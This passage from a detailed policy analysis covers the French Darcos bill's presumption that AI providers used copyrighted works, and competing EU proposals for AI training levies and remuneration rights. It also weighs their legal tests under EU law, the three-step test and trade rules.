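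However, the providers' objection is serious for some models. A company may have deleted the dataset of an older model or bought data from a supplier that kept poor records. A company that builds a product on someone else's open-weight model never had the data. The Conseil d'Etat answers that such a company can bring the model's developer into the lawsuit and pass on the liability, but that may be of little use if the developer is in China and refuses to cooperate.

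Applying the rule to pending cases makes this problem worse, because a provider could lose for not having records that the law didn't require when it trained the model. Limiting the presumption to models trained after the law takes effect would be fairer to providers, but it would also exempt the models that rightholders are complaining about now.

Rudoni asks why France needs a presumption if a court can appoint an expert. Experts sometimes fail to reach a conclusion, and the presumption determines who loses when that happens. It does not stop a provider from giving the court an incomplete dataset, a risk Bodart raised. A dishonest provider would have more reason to do this under the bill, since an apparently clean dataset would help it win.

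### Can France pass this law alone?

The Conseil d'Etat gave the bill a favourable opinion on 19 March 2026, the day before Mensch's article appeared. EU law defines copyright and its exceptions, but it mostly leaves member states to decide how people prove facts in court. France can therefore adopt the presumption on its own, whereas a liability shield would need a change in EU law.

At the Conseil d'Etat's suggestion, senators replaced the word "exploited" with "used", to avoid seeming to redefine the reproduction right. They also limited the presumption to civil cases. The Conseil d'Etat found that the bill respects the right to a fair trial, because the provider can answer with its own evidence.

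Cultural organisations called the opinion conclusive in their March statement, published by SGDL. Rudoni still sees a constitutional risk, because he thinks the presumption would in practice make providers liable. His concern is understandable where a provider has no records, but he overlooks the defences that providers would still have after a court has presumed use. The opinion makes a successful constitutional challenge less likely, but it does not bind the Constitutional Council, which could still review the law.

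### How the bill ran out of time twice

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and the National Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged on 2 June. Maurel wanted an identical text because any amendment would send the bill back to the Senate. The government had not used the accelerated procedure, so he thought an amended bill had little chance of passing before parliament stopped work for the 2027 presidential election.

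Speakers for seven of the ten political groups in the committee debate favoured the bill. President Macron's party, the far-right National Rally (RN) and most of the centre-right Horizons group opposed it, although some of Macron's deputies disagreed with their party. RN's speaker feared endless lawsuits and compared the bill to the Maginot Line, France's failed border defence of 1940.

Three amendments that the committee rejected show what critics wanted to change:

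- Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N°AC15*, asked for several serious and consistent indications instead of one. This would prevent lawsuits based on style alone, but it is so close to the existing rule on evidence that the bill would change little.

- Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°AC9*, wanted to exempt providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. A provider can meet them without listing every site it scraped, so the novelist could still be left without evidence.

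- Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°AC8*, wanted to limit the presumption to works whose owners had opted out. This makes sense for lawfully accessible pages, where the mining exception probably applies anyway. But it would exclude an author who had not opted out and whose book the provider took from a pirate site.

The full Assembly was due to debate the bill on 11 June, a day reserved for the bills of a left-wing opposition group. Debate on such days stops at midnight, even if bills remain. Deputies from Macron's party filed about 110 amendments to the bill's single article, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the French news site Next. At two minutes each, debating them would have taken almost four hours. Cécile Rap-Veber, the head of Sacem, called this obstruction. Deputies never reached the bill, Burnod reported in *Assemblée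 nationale* (2026).

The Socialists put the bill on the agenda for their reserved day, 19 November. According to Satellifacts, two days before, it slipped to seventh place on the agenda, and the content of a compromise meant to make the debate possible was still unclear. The culture committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026). It is unclear how far the amendment met the critics' demands.

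RN then filed more amendments, which Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, describes as another attempt to slow the bill. On 19 November deputies again ran out of time to examine it, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). Nobody appears to have announced a new date. If the Assembly adopts the compromise, the Senate will have to vote again, which makes it harder to pass the law before the presidential election.

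### The campaign against the bill

Mensch repeated his opposition in a LinkedIn post shortly before the November debate. According to Le Fil IA, he argued that the bill would harm France's technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence capabilities, and said he would prefer a levy. He has also said that the bill will affect where Mistral locates its operations, according to Anaël Baulard's opinion piece in Atlantico, *Loi Darcos et IA, vers l’exil des data centers* (2026). Baulard fears that the bill would mainly hurt companies that train their models in France, and wants a European contribution from all providers instead.

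Baulard's fear is partly justified. The Conseil d'Etat expects French courts to apply the presumption to foreign providers whose models are on the French market. But a provider that trained abroad could admit using a novel and still argue that French copyright law did not apply to the copying. Moving future training abroad could therefore reduce Mistral's risk, although it would not protect it from claims over its chatbot's answers.

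The defence argument is weaker. Maurel told the committee that neither the armed forces ministry nor the state employment agency would have to prove anything, because the bill targets providers rather than their customers. The bill could still affect defence indirectly if lawsuits left Mistral with less money to develop military models.

Several deputies who supported the bill insisted that Mistral was not its target. Piron said the company "does not know music", since it mainly serves businesses. But the bill makes no exception for French companies, so it could still affect Mistral. Another deputy, Alexis Corbière, told the committee that the publisher Nouveau Monde Éditions accuses Mistral of using more than 200 of its books.

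AFNUM, a trade association for the digital industry, joined Mistral's campaign with the slogan "negotiate rather than litigate". The industry also warned that some AI models might be withdrawn from France, but gave no examples, as Boero notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026). The warning is hard to assess without knowing which companies might withdraw.

Google took a friendlier approach. Its head in France, Sébastien Missoffe, planned to meet deputies in November and to present the company as a partner of the creative sector at a Paris event on 24 November. La Lettre's *Google lobbies against making AI firms pay for cultural content* (2026) treats this as lobbying against the bill. The bill would change only the burden of proof in court, though the headline makes it sound like a payment scheme.

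On the other side, 81 cultural organisations condemned "generalised looting" in May and argued that sacrificing intellectual property was not an act of sovereignty.

The government took a position close to AFNUM's. According to Le Fil IA, culture minister Catherine Pégard and Anne Le Hénanff, the minister responsible for AI, had reservations about the bill, preferred negotiation to lawsuits and wanted the EU to change its rules. But the government's own talks, held without the threat of a presumption, had already failed. Two deputies who supported the bill claimed the prospect of its adoption had since brought some technology companies back to negotiations. Their claim is plausible but poorly supported, because they named no resulting deals.

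### Stronger lawsuits or no lawsuits

Maurel expects the bill to work mainly by persuading providers to buy licences before anyone sues. Suppose, for example, that a publisher would receive €1 million if it won a case against a provider. If it can establish that the provider used its books, it has a 50% chance of winning the rest of the case. Without the presumption, it has a 20% chance of establishing use, so its overall chance of winning is 10% and its claim is worth €100,000 on average. If the presumption raises the chance of establishing use to 80%, the claim is worth €400,000.

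If the lawsuit costs €150,000, the publisher will probably sue only if the presumption applies. The provider then has a good reason to offer it a licence. For a novelist with a €20,000 claim and the same chances, the presumption would raise the claim's value from €2,000 to €8,000, which is still too little to pay for a lawsuit. She would need to sue together with other authors or through a collecting society.

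Under Mensch's proposal, neither the novelist nor the publisher could sue over training that the shield covered. The fund could help people like the novelist, who can't afford a lawsuit, but the publisher would lose its bargaining power over training.

The bill also does little to help a blogger who never opted out of text and data mining, because a provider could admit using her posts and rely on the exception in Article 4.

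France could have both a levy and a presumption if the levy did not protect AI companies from lawsuits. If it did, the presumption would be of little use in disputes over training, though it might still help with claims over a chatbot's output. Arthur Delaporte, a Socialist deputy, told the committee that he wanted to tax digital giants to fund future works and to ensure that rightholders are paid for past ones. Mistral would probably reject this combination, because it would have to pay the levy and still face lawsuits.

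Maurel estimates that revising the EU rules would take three to five years, whereas French deputies could pass the Senate's version of the bill in a single vote. If they dropped it because Mistral preferred a levy, rightholders might wait years with neither the bill nor a levy. Passing the bill first could also improve the terms of an eventual levy. Providers would be more likely to lose lawsuits, so they would gain more from legal protection, and rightholders could demand a higher rate in return.

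## A detailed version of the levy and the legal tests it faces

On 10 November 2026, Open Future published a discussion paper, *Sharing the value of AI training*, that turns Mensch's outline into a detailed mechanism. As in his proposal, providers would pay a percentage of revenue, and in exchange rightholders would lose the power to forbid training on the open web. Unlike Mensch, Open Future would give creators a legal claim to part of the money.

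The think tank wrote the paper for the European Commission's copyright consultation. It consulted Mistral, the German image-generator company Black Forest Labs and others, but takes sole responsibility for the paper. Mistral's involvement therefore doesn't prove that the company accepts the creators' claim.

The Commission wants better pay for creators and easier access to copyrighted content for AI providers. Open Future argues that these aims conflict as long as the law relies on individual contracts, because stricter opt-outs take data away from providers and broader exceptions leave rightholders unpaid. It thinks a collective payment could serve both.

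### What providers would pay for

A company would owe the levy if it sold access on the EU market to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever it had its headquarters or trained the model. A company that trained a model but never sold access to it would owe nothing.

Mensch's levy would apply to every commercial provider, even one that trained only on licensed books. Open Future would exempt that provider, as well as a manufacturer that trained its model only on its own sensor data. These exemptions make the levy easier to defend under the Padawan ruling. Few large models would qualify for an exemption, since nearly all of them were trained on data from the web.

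Open Future proposes a more precise levy than Mensch's, a percentage of what a company earns in the EU from supplying "model access". If a carmaker buys a model from Mistral together with six months of engineers' time, only the fee for the model should count.

The levy is harder to apply to products with built-in AI, such as Google's. Open Future lists "the unit of use for deemed model access" among its unsettled questions. The phrase seems to mean that a company that builds a model into its own product would count as supplying access to it, and that the law would need some measure of use, perhaps tokens, to value that access. The choice of measure would largely determine how much Google would pay.

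Research would be exempt, and so would developing a model and releasing it under an open-source licence. But anyone who then sold access to the model would pay. If a cloud company in Frankfurt earned €10 million a year by running a free Chinese model for its customers, it would owe €100,000 at a rate of 1%, and the Chinese developer would owe nothing. Mensch's terms left this case open. The levy would still not apply to a bank that ran the model on its own computers.

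Open Future has yet to decide exactly which models count as open. This matters because some developers publish a model's parameters under licences that restrict what others may do with them.

### A photographer on the open web

A freelance photographer might show her work on her own website, sell pictures to magazines, and disallow AI crawlers in her robots.txt file. Today, a provider that copies her site anyway cannot rely on the mining exception, so she could sue if she found out. Under Open Future's mechanism, her opt-out would no longer affect training.

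In return, she would get a remuneration right that she could exercise only through a collecting society. She could not sign it away, which would protect her from her own clients. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben, 2026) describes how creators can miss out when publishers license their work for training. A creator who sold all her rights for a one-off fee can hardly claim more later. A publisher may also call its deal with an AI company a "data delivery contract" and argue that it does not have to share the income. Many creators don't enforce the rights they do have, because they fear nobody will hire them again.

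This uncertainty already exists in the Netherlands, where the developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, have promised news publishers half of its licence revenue in exchange for their articles. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, the Dutch authors' union says it is still unclear whether and how the journalists will be paid. Open Future would avoid this problem by guaranteeing authors and performers a share of its fund, whereas Mensch would only let the photographer apply for a grant.

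At a 1% rate, however, the photographer's claim is unlikely to bring her a significant income. Suppose the fund collected €200 million a year, the earlier estimate for three providers, and gave 70% to creators and rightholders, with half of that reserved for authors and performers. If two million people were entitled to payment from the resulting €70 million, they would receive an average of €35 a year. The percentages and the number of people are invented.

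Open Future says rightholders would keep control of their work by restricting access to it rather than by opting out. For the photographer, this would mean putting her portfolio behind a login. Picture editors could then no longer find it through a search engine, and being found is the main reason to have a public portfolio. She would have to give up much of her visibility to keep her work from training an image generator that competes with her.

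### A newspaper with a paywall

A newspaper that keeps most of its articles behind a paywall would be in a much better position. Those articles would stay outside the mechanism, so a provider would need a licence to train on them. The newspaper could also charge a chatbot company for retrieving its articles to answer questions, because Open Future would not apply the mechanism to such uses. It would receive a share of the fund for the articles it publishes freely.

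Mensch also leaves chatbot answers to licensing. Open Future's terms specify whether the shield covers training on paywalled articles, at least for copies on the newspaper's own site, but his do not.

Open Future's mechanism does not fully solve the problem of copies on other sites. A subscriber might still paste a paywalled article into an open forum. If the law treated that copy as publicly available, the paywall would protect the newspaper's articles only until someone leaked them. If the law did not treat it that way, providers would again have to find out who owns the text on billions of pages.

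The mechanism could also encourage newspapers to put more articles behind paywalls, because a free article would earn a small part of a shared fund, while a closed archive could earn a negotiated price. Many newspapers would keep some articles free to attract readers, but the incentive would work against Open Future's aim of sustaining public information.

A provider that bought a licence for the archive would still owe the full levy on its revenue. In a two-part series on collective licensing, Wolters Kluwer warns that companies with existing licences could pay twice for the same use. The risk is smaller under Open Future's plan, because the levy and the licence would mostly cover different material. But a provider with an older licence for articles that are also free online could still pay twice.

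### Money for libraries and other public stewards

Open Future would give a significant, fixed share of the fund to organisations that look after publicly available content, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. It has not decided how large that share should be.

The beneficiaries do not include public AI infrastructure, which Paul Keller had wanted a levy to support. In his earlier article for Bot Populi, Keller conceded that copyright-based licensing may work better for music and film. If so, it is less obvious that a single fund should cover every kind of work.

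Creative Commons suggested a simpler fund in its October submission to the same consultation. A levy would support the open information ecosystem. Individual rightholders, such as the photographer, could still opt out, but they would have no right to remuneration. Providers would get no liability shield, so they would have little reason to support the fund.

| | Mensch | Open Future | Creative Commons |
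|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All commercial providers | Sellers of access to models trained on publicly available content | Not specified |
| Opt-outs | Presumably overridden | End for publicly available content | Continue |
| Creators' claim to payment | None | Yes, through collecting societies | None |
| Who benefits | Makers of new content and the cultural sector | Rightholders, plus libraries and other stewards | The open information ecosystem |
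| Training on paywalled content | Unclear | Needs a licence | Rightholders can restrict access |

### A tax or a copyright measure?

The EU usually adopts copyright directives under its power to harmonise the single market. Parliament must approve them, along with at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. But Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which grants this power, excludes "fiscal provisions", and tax measures normally need the agreement of every government.

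A similar plan failed because of this rule. In 2018, the Commission proposed a 3% tax on certain EU revenues of large digital companies. Ireland and a few other countries opposed it, and governments gave up on it the following year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have operations in Dublin, so Ireland might well veto a tax on AI revenue too.

Lawmakers could not avoid a veto just by calling the charge a levy, because EU judges look at a law's aim and content to decide whether it has the right legal basis. A payment to rightholders for the use of their works looks like copyright law, while a charge on revenue that pays for culture in general looks more like a tax.

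A 2001 EU directive offers a precedent for a percentage payment under copyright law. It entitles visual artists to a share of the price when an art dealer or auction house resells their work. The rate generally starts at 4% and falls as the price rises, and artists cannot waive the right. The EU adopted the directive under its single-market powers, not as a tax. But the money goes to the artist whose work is sold, whereas most of an AI levy would go to people whose individual contribution nobody can measure.

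The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-470/14* (2016) also supports charging those who use the works. Spain had paid rightholders for private copying from the state budget, and the Court ruled that this breached the copyright directive because it did not ensure that only the users of private copies bore the cost. By the same logic, AI providers rather than taxpayers should pay for the use of works in training.

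Open Future's levy has the best chance of passing by majority vote, because rightholders would have a claim and only companies that sell access to models trained on public content would pay. The share for libraries is the weak point, because a library that has scanned old newspapers may own no copyright in them, and an opposing government could argue that this part of the levy is a tax.

Mensch's version is harder to classify. The levy resembles a price because providers would receive legal protection in return, but the people whose works they used would have no claim to the money. Creative Commons' fund looks most like a tax, since providers would get no legal protection and rightholders would have no claim to the money.

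If the levy counted as a tax and a government vetoed it, nine or more countries could try to adopt it among themselves under the EU's enhanced cooperation procedure. The fund would then receive nothing from sales in the countries that stayed out, which would probably include Ireland.

### The three-step test

A law that ends opt-outs must also satisfy the three-step test, an international limit on copyright exceptions. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, sets out the test for the reproduction right, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the EU have adopted versions of it. To be lawful, an exception must meet all three conditions: it must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests.

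Creative Commons' fund would largely avoid the test because rightholders would keep their current rights. Mensch's and Open Future's versions would both have to pass it.

A WTO panel held in 2000 that "certain special cases" means exceptions that are clearly defined and narrow in scope. An exception covering nearly everything on the open web does not seem narrow. But Wolters Kluwer notes that exceptions for private copying also affect many works and still qualify, so a precise purpose and scope may matter more than the number of works. Open Future's version fits this requirement better because it limits the exception to content without access controls. Mensch's legal protection for using "materials accessible on the web" could cover a pirated novel on an open site.

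Lawyers disagree most about the second step. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that if an exception conflicts with the normal ways of earning money from works, no levy can make it lawful. The post counts the loss of licence income from training as one such conflict. It sees another when AI output replaces human work in a whole part of the market, even if the output copies no particular work. The post mentions that Amazon restricted submissions to its self-publishing service because of a flood of AI-generated books.

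Martin Senftleben rejects the market argument in his Kluwer Copyright Blog post *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*. He stresses that the test refers to the exploitation of "the work", meaning a particular work, and that copyright lets anyone use ideas and styles. A photographer who loses commissions to an image generator that imitates her style therefore cannot show a conflict at this step. He adds that if she could, lawmakers would have to abandon every paid exception and rely on licences, which favour large rightholders.

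Senftleben's argument from the wording is the stronger of the two. The effect on policy is a reason to hope he is right but does not show what the treaty means. His reading also mainly addresses competition from AI output and is a weaker answer to publishers that already sell training licences.

The photographer is unlikely to earn much from AI training on one picture among billions, so a court might not consider training an important way of exploiting the picture. A newspaper that licenses its whole archive to AI companies has a better case. Open Future's version protects that market as long as the archive is behind a paywall. Mensch's version would be more likely to fail if the shield let providers copy the archive without a licence.

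Even the stricter post accepts a levy for much commercial training if the amount reflects "verifiable market impact", but a single percentage of revenue does not reflect it. Lawmakers could charge more for an image generator that competes with photographers than for a model that sorts customer emails, but they would have to divide the revenue of models that do both between the two uses.

Payment matters most at the third step. Senftleben explains that, since a 1967 conference in Stockholm, lawmakers have accepted that fair remuneration can make an otherwise unreasonable harm acceptable. Geiger (2025) cites a similar 1971 German constitutional ruling on schoolbooks. The judges accepted that the public interest could justify taking away an author's right to refuse, but held that the author did not have to provide the work for free.

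Open Future's version would pay the photographer something, though it is doubtful whether €35 a year would count as fair. Under Mensch's version, she would lose her right to refuse and might never receive a grant. His proposal would therefore probably need to entitle creators to payment in order to pass the third step.

Wolters Kluwer's more basic objection is that denying creators any way to refuse may be disproportionate, however much they are paid. Open Future can reply that creators may still restrict access to their work. This is a better answer for a newspaper, which can use a paywall, than for a photographer, who may need to show work publicly to find clients.

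The Berne Convention also forbids countries from making copyright depend on formalities, such as registration. Some lawyers think the opt-out already breaks this rule, because authors lose a right unless they publish a machine-readable notice. Open Future would abolish the opt-out, but authors would have to build a paywall to keep the same right, and that requirement could face a similar objection.

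Open Future's version could plausibly pass the test if lawmakers defined public content carefully and set a high enough rate. But Wolters Kluwer doubts that an exception narrow enough to pass would give providers the legal certainty they want. For instance, if the exception covered only the copies providers make for training, providers could still face claims over a chatbot that repeats song lyrics.

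### A licence that creators could still refuse

Extended collective licensing, which resembles Parliament's idea for news in chatbot answers, would cause fewer problems under the three-step test. A collecting society's licence would cover a photographer who never joined the society, unless she opted out. EU law already allows member states to introduce such schemes where getting permission from each rightholder is impractical.

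Spain tried this for AI, according to Wolters Kluwer. The government published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations. The draft would have required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of an opt-out. It did not explain how to comply when a model had already been trained, though a developer may have to retrain the model to remove a single work.

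A Spanish licence would also be valid only in Spain. A national scheme cannot override Article 4, so providers would need the licence only for works whose owners had reserved their rights under the mining exception, and those owners could opt out of the licence too. An EU-wide scheme could avoid these problems, but it would need new legislation and would still leave providers with works they could not use. That may be why Mistral prefers a levy.

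### What earlier EU rulings imply

Four CJEU rulings suggest which parts of a levy would be easiest to defend. They interpret existing directives, so a new directive could depart from some of them. But EU judges could strike down a law that interfered too much with intellectual property, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

The CJEU's *Hewlett-Packard v Reprobel* (2015) concerned Belgian levies on copying devices. Reprobel, a collecting society, had demanded €49.20 for each multifunction printer that Hewlett-Packard imported. Belgian law gave half of the money to publishers, who did not have to pass any of it on to authors. The Court held that this was unlawful, because the directive gave the reproduction right to authors and certain others, but not to publishers. The publishers were therefore taking compensation meant for people harmed by the copying.

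The EU changed this in 2019 by letting member states give a share of such compensation to publishers that have acquired rights from authors. The newspaper could therefore probably receive money under a new levy, but the judgment is still a good argument for the share that Open Future would guarantee authors. Mensch's fund, which guarantees authors nothing, would be harder to defend as compensation.

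In Reprobel, the Court also repeated that rightholders need not accept copying from unlawful sources in exchange for compensation, because requiring them to do so would encourage piracy. If the same principle applied to AI, a provider that copied works from a pirate library could still face claims over those copies even if it paid the levy.

A levy can still support institutions as well as individuals. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), an Austrian collecting society claimed about €1.86 million from Amazon for recording media sold in the first half of 2004. Austrian law required the society to give half of its levy income to social and cultural institutions. The CJEU accepted this indirect compensation provided that the institutions actually benefited the people entitled to it and did not exclude foreigners.

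Austria had difficulty meeting those conditions. When the case returned to Vienna, the Commercial Court found the distribution discriminatory, according to DWW's *Austrian court dismisses claim against Amazon for payment of private copying levies*. The court also objected that companies could not easily reclaim the levy for devices that nobody used for private copying. This was a first-instance decision, so it is better evidence of the legal risk than of the final state of the law.

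Open Future's payments to libraries would face a similar problem. Suppose a levy raises €100, with €70 going to rightholders and €30 to stewards such as libraries. If €70 is fair compensation for the use of the works, rightholders have received all they are due. If fair compensation is €100, the stewards are receiving €30 that belongs to rightholders, unless projects such as digitising old newspapers also benefit the photographer. Lawmakers could call the €30 a separate public contribution, but it would then look more like a tax, which any government could veto.

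Mensch's fund would have a different problem under this ruling because it would invest in new European content. That is a normal aim for cultural policy, but if the money counted as compensation, excluding an American photographer whose pictures had trained a model could be discriminatory.

A third ruling, Soulier and Doke (2016), seems at first to threaten any scheme that does not require authors' consent. France had let a collecting society authorise digital editions of out-of-print books unless the authors objected. The Court found that authors who have not been individually notified do not consent merely by staying silent (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2017). Individually notifying every photographer and blogger on the web would be impossible.

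The ruling does not prevent Open Future's mechanism, however. CMS's *Access to out of print books* notes that the consent requirement is subject to the exceptions in EU law. France's scheme was not among those exceptions, whereas Open Future wants the EU itself to change the rules. Soulier and Doke would be a serious obstacle if France tried to introduce Mensch's shield alone, but a much smaller one to a new EU directive.

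The fourth ruling concerns who may share the money. Ireland had excluded some foreign performers from payments for recorded music played in places such as bars. In *Judgment in Case C-265/19* (2020), usually called RAAP, the CJEU held that a member state may not exclude performers merely because they come from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

An American photographer could use the same reasoning to claim a share of Open Future's fund. The EU legislature has more freedom than a member state to restrict such payments, but the Berne Convention generally requires countries to treat foreign authors like their own. European politicians would probably find Mensch's grants for new European work easier to defend to voters than large payments to Americans.

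### How the United States might respond

American companies would pay most of the levy. In the estimate for three providers at a 1% rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay about €192 million of the €200 million total. The United States has strongly opposed earlier digital charges that fell mainly on American companies.

France introduced a 3% digital services tax in 2019. American trade officials concluded that it discriminated against US companies, and in 2020 they announced 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags. They suspended the tariffs before collecting any. In June 2025, Canada dropped its own digital tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That December, the office of the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules, and named Mistral as a possible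 target.

The EU would have some good legal defences. WTO rules on services forbid a country from treating foreign companies worse than its own in sectors it has agreed to open. The French tax applied only to groups with more than €750 million in worldwide digital revenue, which spared nearly all French companies. Mensch's levy has no such threshold, and Mistral would pay a larger share of its worldwide revenue than most of its American competitors would. Exempting the first few million euros would help start-ups but weaken this defence slightly, although American companies would get the same exemption.

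How the fund spent its money could also cause a trade dispute. American companies would supply nearly all of the money, but Mensch's proposal would support only Europe's cultural sectors. Under Open Future's version, American creators could also receive money, which would make the levy easier to defend in a trade dispute but make it harder to persuade European voters to support it.

A legal victory might have little effect, however. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing. Even before that, the United States lost to the EU in the 2000 panel decision on the three-step test but kept the exemption that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. It instead paid $3.3 million into a fund for European music creators.

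The United States could also impose tariffs without a WTO ruling. A 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of goods, as in the French case, would cost up to $325 million a year if trade did not fall. That is more than the three providers would pay into the fund with a 1% levy, and exporters with no connection to AI would bear part of the cost.

Unlike a digital services tax, the levies proposed by Mensch and Open Future would give American companies permission to train on public content. This could make providers facing lawsuits in Europe less hostile to the levy. It would probably do less to persuade the US government, which has objected to European charges even when, on paper, they applied equally to European companies.

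## The Commission's review and Germany's plan to charge for AI output

Mensch's liability shield would need a change in EU law, which normally only the European Commission can propose. The Commission began reviewing EU copyright rules in May 2026 but had not published a draft law by the end of November. Meanwhile, a growing group of governments urged it to act, and Germany sent it a plan to make AI companies pay when their systems generate content that competes with human works. Under the plan, rightholders could still refuse to let the companies train on their works.

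### What the Commission asked

The review started with a call for evidence, in which the Commission invites comments before deciding what to propose. The European Pirate Party's *Consultation Feedback* (2026), one of the replies, dates the call to 13 May and describes the review as a "targeted initiative". The Commission therefore seems to want to change selected rules rather than rewrite the 2019 directive. Open Future noted that the review aims both to improve pay for creators and to make content easier for AI providers to access. Mensch could argue that his levy serves both aims.

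A more detailed consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November. The European Commission announced it in *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* and sought views from rightholders, AI providers, collecting societies, researchers, national authorities and consumer groups. It asked about AI, the piracy of live events, scientific research and the "equitable remuneration" of performers and music producers. The last topic, which has little to do with AI, concerns an existing remuneration right for recorded music. The Commission is reconsidering how that right applies to non-EU recordings, the issue in the RAAP case.

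The form, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has three parts on AI: a general one, one on licensing and enforcement, and one on AI imitations of performers. Neither a levy nor a remuneration right for training appears in the headings. That fits the Commission's promise in the spring to make licences easier to conclude, but it does not rule out other kinds of payment. Respondents could attach their own documents, and Creative Commons, Open Future and the German government used the consultation to suggest a payment that does not depend on individual licences.

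The Commission has also shown some interest in collective licences. In a separate questionnaire on the 2019 directive, it asked whether extended collective licensing had made protected content easier to use, and whether respondents knew of any new agreements. Corint Media, a German collecting society, pointed out that its rightholders are broadcasters and publishers. A society can sign up such companies one by one, so extended licences matter less for them than for individual creators.

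Mistral does not appear to have published its own reply, so its playbook and its part in Open Future's discussions are the best evidence of what it wants from the review.

### Why the number of governments keeps changing

Governments had been discussing the subject for some time. Denmark, which then chaired the governments' meetings in the Council of the EU, described "a growing inequality between copyright holders and the tech industry" in its *Presidency Stocktaking Paper* (2025). News reports since then have given different numbers of countries calling for action, mainly because they describe different initiatives.

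| Date | Governments | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 15 culture ministries, led by Portugal | Effective protection of the cultural sector from AI development |
| 12 May 2026 | Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain | An assessment of whether EU copyright law can cope with AI |
| 17 November 2026 | Germany and ten others | A proposal for new legislation |
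| 20 November 2026 | Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and nine others | A proposal as soon as possible |
| 3 December 2026 | Germany and twelve others | Revised rules that oblige AI companies to pay creators |

The eight governments in the second row brought up the subject at a meeting of culture ministers the day before the Commission issued its call for evidence. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI* reports that Spain's minister, Ernest Urtasun, raised three legal issues, including the scope of the provision that allows copying under certain conditions, apparently the mining exception. France hardly took part, and Szczepanski remarked on its culture minister's absence.

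Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026), published three days before the ministers' debate of 20 November, reported that eleven governments wanted new legislation. Fifteen backed the call at the meeting, so four more probably joined in between. Some reports give the figure as fourteen because they leave out Germany, which led the initiative.

France was now among the supporters of an EU law, but this did not commit it to the presumption of use in the Darcos bill, about which the French government had reservations.

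According to Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, the fifteen want appropriate payment for creators and rightholders. Wolfram Weimer, the German government's commissioner for culture, also called for more transparency about training data, better enforcement, and continued lawful access for AI companies to protected content. The request for access is closest to Mistral's interests, but it falls far short of protection from lawsuits. Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, reports that Weimer said creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry.

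The thirteen governments seem to have made a separate request. 24 Orë's *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (2026) reports that they approached the Commission on 3 December, almost two weeks after the culture ministers met. The lower number does not show that two governments changed their minds, and some of the thirteen may not have been among the fifteen.

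An AFP report on this request, in Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), adds that "Brussels" had already demanded that AI companies pay creators. AFP most likely means the European Parliament, whose March resolution called for payment, rather than the Commission, as readers often assume. The Commission had only asked questions. The eight governments had also relied on Parliament's resolution, and their note, the Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026), begins with the vote on it.

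A copyright directive needs the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The group has 15 governments and is probably close to the population threshold, since Germany, France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria alone account for about 59%.

This is weaker support for a levy than it seems, though, because the fifteen asked for a proposal without agreeing on how companies should pay. Culture ministers also do not always speak for their whole government. In *Call to safeguard copyright in AI development backed by most EU countries*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected the 15 culture ministries that made a similar appeal in 2025 to clash with economy ministries, which would have a say in any new law.

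### How Germany's plan would work

Stefanie Hubig, Germany's justice minister, outlined the plan at a copyright conference on 9 November. On 27 November the news agency dpa reported that the government had included the plan in its reply to the Commission's consultation. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the fullest account and notes that the government had not yet published the reply.

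If a hotel in Hamburg asked Suno for a folk song to use in an advertisement, Suno would have to pay because the song would compete with music that people write for such purposes. Hubig wants the payment to be due "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output", so Suno would owe it even if the song didn't resemble an existing one. A collecting society would receive the money and distribute it to rightholders.

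Only rightholders who let AI companies train on their works for free would get a share. A songwriter who opted out would get nothing from the collecting society, but she could negotiate a licence with Suno herself. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, gives Warner Music and Universal Music as examples of companies that have already made such deals.

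Germany would keep the mining exception and its opt-out, and add a payment for rightholders who do not opt out. The government also wants to make opting out easier and to let rightholders check whether AI companies comply. Any provider that offers a model in the EU would have to show that it respects EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model.

The money would belong to rightholders, so the plan would be a remuneration right, unlike Mensch's cultural fund. It would be easier to defend as copyright law than as a tax, and it would raise fewer problems under the three-step test because rightholders would keep the right to refuse. But providers would get no liability shield, so Mistral would face a new cost and still carry the legal risk that Mensch wanted to remove.

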